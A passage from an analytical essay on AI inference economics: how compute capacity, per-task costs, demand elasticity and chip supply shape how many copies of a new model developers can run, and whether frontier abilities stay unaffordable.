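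The cost per task also depends on how hard the user tells the model to think. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort cost about $10 per task on a set of tests by the evaluator Artificial Analysis. At low effort, it used about a tenth as many output tokens. In the most extreme case in Gundlach and colleagues' paper, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 to solve the abstract puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark.

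Businesses spend most of their AI model budgets on the more expensive models. Dubach cites a survey in which open-weight models handled 19% of companies' tokens but received 4% of their spending. By those figures, companies paid about 5.6 times as much per token for other models. Lower prices for last year's capabilities therefore do little to relieve a shortage of the newest model, unless customers are willing to use an older one.

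### How fast capacity is growing

Worldwide capacity to run agents has grown 4.6-fold a year, while raw computing power has grown 2.6-fold. Newer chips account for most of the gap. Agents depend heavily on memory bandwidth, and Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth shipped with AI chips has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, nearly as fast as agent capacity. Epoch counts chips when they ship, so some of that bandwidth wasn't yet in use. Li expects growth in agent capacity to slow.

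The supply of high-bandwidth memory still limits chip production more than money does. According to Dubach, five large technology companies spent $230 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, almost four times as much as two years earlier. The chipmaker TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, Scientific American reported.

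A developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply if the developer takes a larger share of it. Anthropic's spending on computing has been rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If they took all of it, they would have 3.3 to 5 times as much, and after that their combined computing power could grow only as fast as the world's total.

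Anthropic and OpenAI may secure a large share of the world's compute. In the podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), the chip analyst Dylan Patel argued that the two companies can outbid others for chips because they earn more from each one. The episode also discusses a shift from inference to training as AI takes over more AI research, which would leave less of the added compute for customers.

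### How many copies each new model gets

If a developer's capacity grows at the same rate as the world's, and it gives each new model the same share of its chips, then:

growth in copies = growth in capacity ÷ growth in work per agent-hour

Work per agent-hour is the amount of chip time that one copy uses in an hour. It rises if the model is larger, keeps more text in its cache or writes faster. With 4.6 times the capacity, the results are:

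| Work per agent-hour, compared with the previous model | Copies, compared with the previous model |
|---|---|
| The same | 4.6 times as many |
| 2 times | 2.3 times as many |
| 4.6 times | The same number |
| 5 times | 0.92 times as many |
| 10 times | 0.46 times as many |

If models come out six months apart, capacity grows only about 2.1-fold between them. If the newer model needs twice the work per agent-hour, almost the same number of copies could run as before.

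A model can also need more tokens per task without needing more work per agent-hour. Suppose it reasons five times as long but is no larger, keeps no more text in its cache and writes no faster. The developer can then run 4.6 times as many copies as a year earlier, but each takes five times as long to finish a task. The number of tasks completed in a day therefore falls by 8%, even though more copies are running.

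The rising price of running frontier benchmarks gives a rough idea of how much the work per task has grown. If work rose exactly in line with price, a 4.6-fold increase in capacity would allow about 1.5 times as many tasks when the price rose threefold, but only a quarter as many when it rose 18-fold. The true numbers would be lower, because computing became cheaper over the same period, so work per task grew more than the price did.

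Those benchmarks overstate the problem for everyday use, though, because they consist largely of hard questions that make a reasoning model think for a long time. For routine work, customers can choose a lower effort setting or a smaller model. The data also end in November 2025. Since then, OpenAI has trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens, and Anthropic has cut the price of its most capable class of model by more than two-thirds in seven months. The number of copies available at launch probably rises in most years, but occasionally falls when a developer releases an unusually large model.

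### Whether demand will keep outrunning supply

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The growth in use has been very large:

| Service | Period | Growth in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All Google products | May 2024 to May 2026 | 330-fold, or about 18-fold a year |
| Google's model APIs | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 4.6-fold |
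| OpenRouter | 20 months | 256-fold, or about 27-fold a year |

The figures Dubach collected don't measure a shortage directly. They count only tokens that chips processed, so they leave out unmet demand. The totals can also grow faster than the supply of chips if customers switch to small models or send longer prompts, which take less computation per token than output. OpenRouter also started from a small base and may have gained customers who used to buy elsewhere.

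Lower prices create some of the demand. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Mert Demirer and colleagues, whom Dubach cites, estimated a short-run elasticity for tokens "just above one". Dubach gives the example of a bank with $2 million to spend on AI contract review. If the price of tokens falls by 90%, the bank reviews ten times as many contracts and still spends $2 million.

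The same reasoning gives the effect on chips. Suppose greater efficiency lets a chip produce k times as many tokens, and the developer cuts its price by the same factor. If the elasticity is e, customers buy kᵉ times as many tokens, and:

chips needed afterwards = chips needed before × kᵉ⁻¹

With an elasticity of exactly 1, a tenfold gain in efficiency leaves the number of chips needed unchanged. At 1.1, the developer needs 26% more chips, and at 0.8 it needs 37% fewer. So cheaper inference probably doesn't do much by itself to end a shortage. Cutting prices without becoming more efficient, for example to match a competitor, makes a shortage worse. Additional chips relieve a shortage, provided that new abilities don't raise demand at the same time.

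Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the shortage of computing power to continue even though his firm's tests show the cost of inference at equal quality falling about 60-fold a year. *推理或超越石油成全球最大市场* (龙) quotes him as saying that better models widen the range of useful tasks faster than computing power grows.

In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans calls the present situation transitory. Evans accepts that the market has been short of capacity since 2022, but attributes the crunch of early 2026 to sudden demand from a single use, software development. More than a trillion dollars' worth of data centers is on the way, and inference is becoming more efficient.

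A forecast from Goldman Sachs supports Evans's view. According to Quartz, the bank expects the world to use 24 times as many tokens in 2030 as in 2026, with 4.6 times as many queries a day. Each query would then use about five times as many tokens, but total token use would grow only 2.2-fold a year, less than half the recent growth in agent capacity. If both rates held, the shortage would end well before 2030.

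However, such forecasts depend on guesses about what future models will be useful for, and demand can grow much faster where people don't pay for their own use. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes how quickly OpenAI's researchers have adopted agents. Monthly doubling would multiply use by about 4,000 in a year, so it can't last long, but even a few months of it across many companies would absorb a year's growth in capacity.

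The reports of Anthropic returning rented capacity in November suggest that a developer can have spare chips between releases and still run short when a new model arrives. Launch limits could therefore remain common even if supply catches up with demand on average.

### Ord and Denain on who can afford new abilities

Falling prices also matter to the dispute over whether the newest abilities will stay too expensive for most people. Ord argues that a developer that spends $1 billion on training can recover it from 100 million customers at $10 each, and all of them can use the same model. If the improvement comes from extra inference that costs $10 per task, each customer has to pay that for every task, however many other customers there are. People and companies with more money can then buy better answers.

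Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI accepted much of this but thought Ord had underestimated how fast costs fall, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026). If the price of a given level of capability falls tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 today will cost $5,000 in one year and $500 in two. If the price falls fivefold a year, the task will cost $2,000 in two years.

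How long a buyer has to wait depends on the gap between what a task costs and what it is worth. If it costs C now and is worth V to the buyer, and the price falls by a factor of r each year, then:

years until the task is worth buying = log(C / V) / log(r)

A task that costs $50,000 to run and is worth $500 would break even after 2.9 years if prices fall fivefold a year, 2 years if they fall tenfold, and 1.8 years at Roodman and Bye's average of 13-fold. The wait could be shorter because prices fall fastest for new abilities, but nobody knows whether the early drop is as steep for tasks that need this much reasoning.

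Denain's reply is convincing for any particular ability, because almost everything that was expensive at first has become cheap within a few years. But falling prices don't remove the inequality that concerns Ord. By the time the $50,000 task costs $500, there will probably be another $50,000 task that only the best models can do. Someone with a fixed $500 budget gets steadily better AI but stays about two years behind.

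Such a cost barrier could slow a new model's wider effects for much longer than a few weeks of sign-up pauses would. But it would not stop buyers who already value the task at $50,000, such as large companies, governments or well-funded criminal groups.

### A jump that meets a large fleet

The throttle hypothesis is weakest if a capability jump arrives when its developer already has a very large number of chips. Suppose that in late 2027 a developer can run 5 million copies of its best model, which is within the range implied by Li and Bye's worldwide estimate. It then finishes a far more capable one. The number of copies it can run depends on how much work each needs and how much of the fleet it reassigns:

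| Work per agent-hour, compared with the old model | Copies on 20% of the fleet | Copies on 60% of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 10 million | 30 million |
| The same | 1 million | 3 million |
| 5 times | 200,000 | 600,000 |

Even the smallest of these numbers is two-thirds of what Davidson calculated for GPT-4 running on all its training chips. Customers might want 50 million copies and complain about strict caps, but the developer would still have a workforce the size of a large city's. A shortage relative to demand would then be weak evidence of how fast the model could change things.

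For this to happen suddenly, among other things, the new ability would have to come without a large increase in the computation each copy does. This hasn't been the usual pattern, since o1, GPT-4.5 and Mythos Preview were all expensive to use when they appeared. GPT-5 is a partial exception, because it was more capable than GPT-4.5 and far cheaper, although OpenAI had released other strong reasoning models in between. But the expensive period may be short. At the initial rate Roodman and Bye found, the price of a new level of performance falls almost ninefold in six months.

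The model would also have to run well on chips the developer already owns. Patel points out that developers design models and chips to suit each other. DeepSeek's models run very well on Nvidia's Hopper chips, for example, but poorly on Google's TPUs. A developer with several kinds of chips might need time to adapt a new model to all of them.

The developer would then have to take those chips away from other work. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 showed that it could move chips between training projects within about a week. Taking chips from paying customers, who may have contracts, is harder. But if the new model earned much more per chip, or was much more useful for research, the developer would have a strong reason to do it.

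The copies would need useful work they could do with little supervision. Few companies could hand whole jobs to a million agents in a week. AI research inside the developer is a more likely use. But Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may depend on how well they can divide a problem, coordinate and recombine their results.

Finally, neither the developer nor a government could hold the model back for safety reasons, as happened with Mythos Preview, Astra and Fable 5. Such a delay would mainly affect customers, unless it also covered internal use.

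A jump in efficiency could have a similar effect without any new model. If engineers found a way to serve an existing model with a tenth of the chip time, the developer could run ten times as many copies once it updated its software. It might not announce the change publicly, so outsiders would have little warning.

Gains that large have usually built up over many months. They could come faster from algorithms that help much more at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A developer that had tested the idea only on small models could be surprised by the larger gain. Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months,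 which would make a very large surprise less likely. The example is also about training, and a more efficient training run doesn't always produce a model that is cheaper to use.
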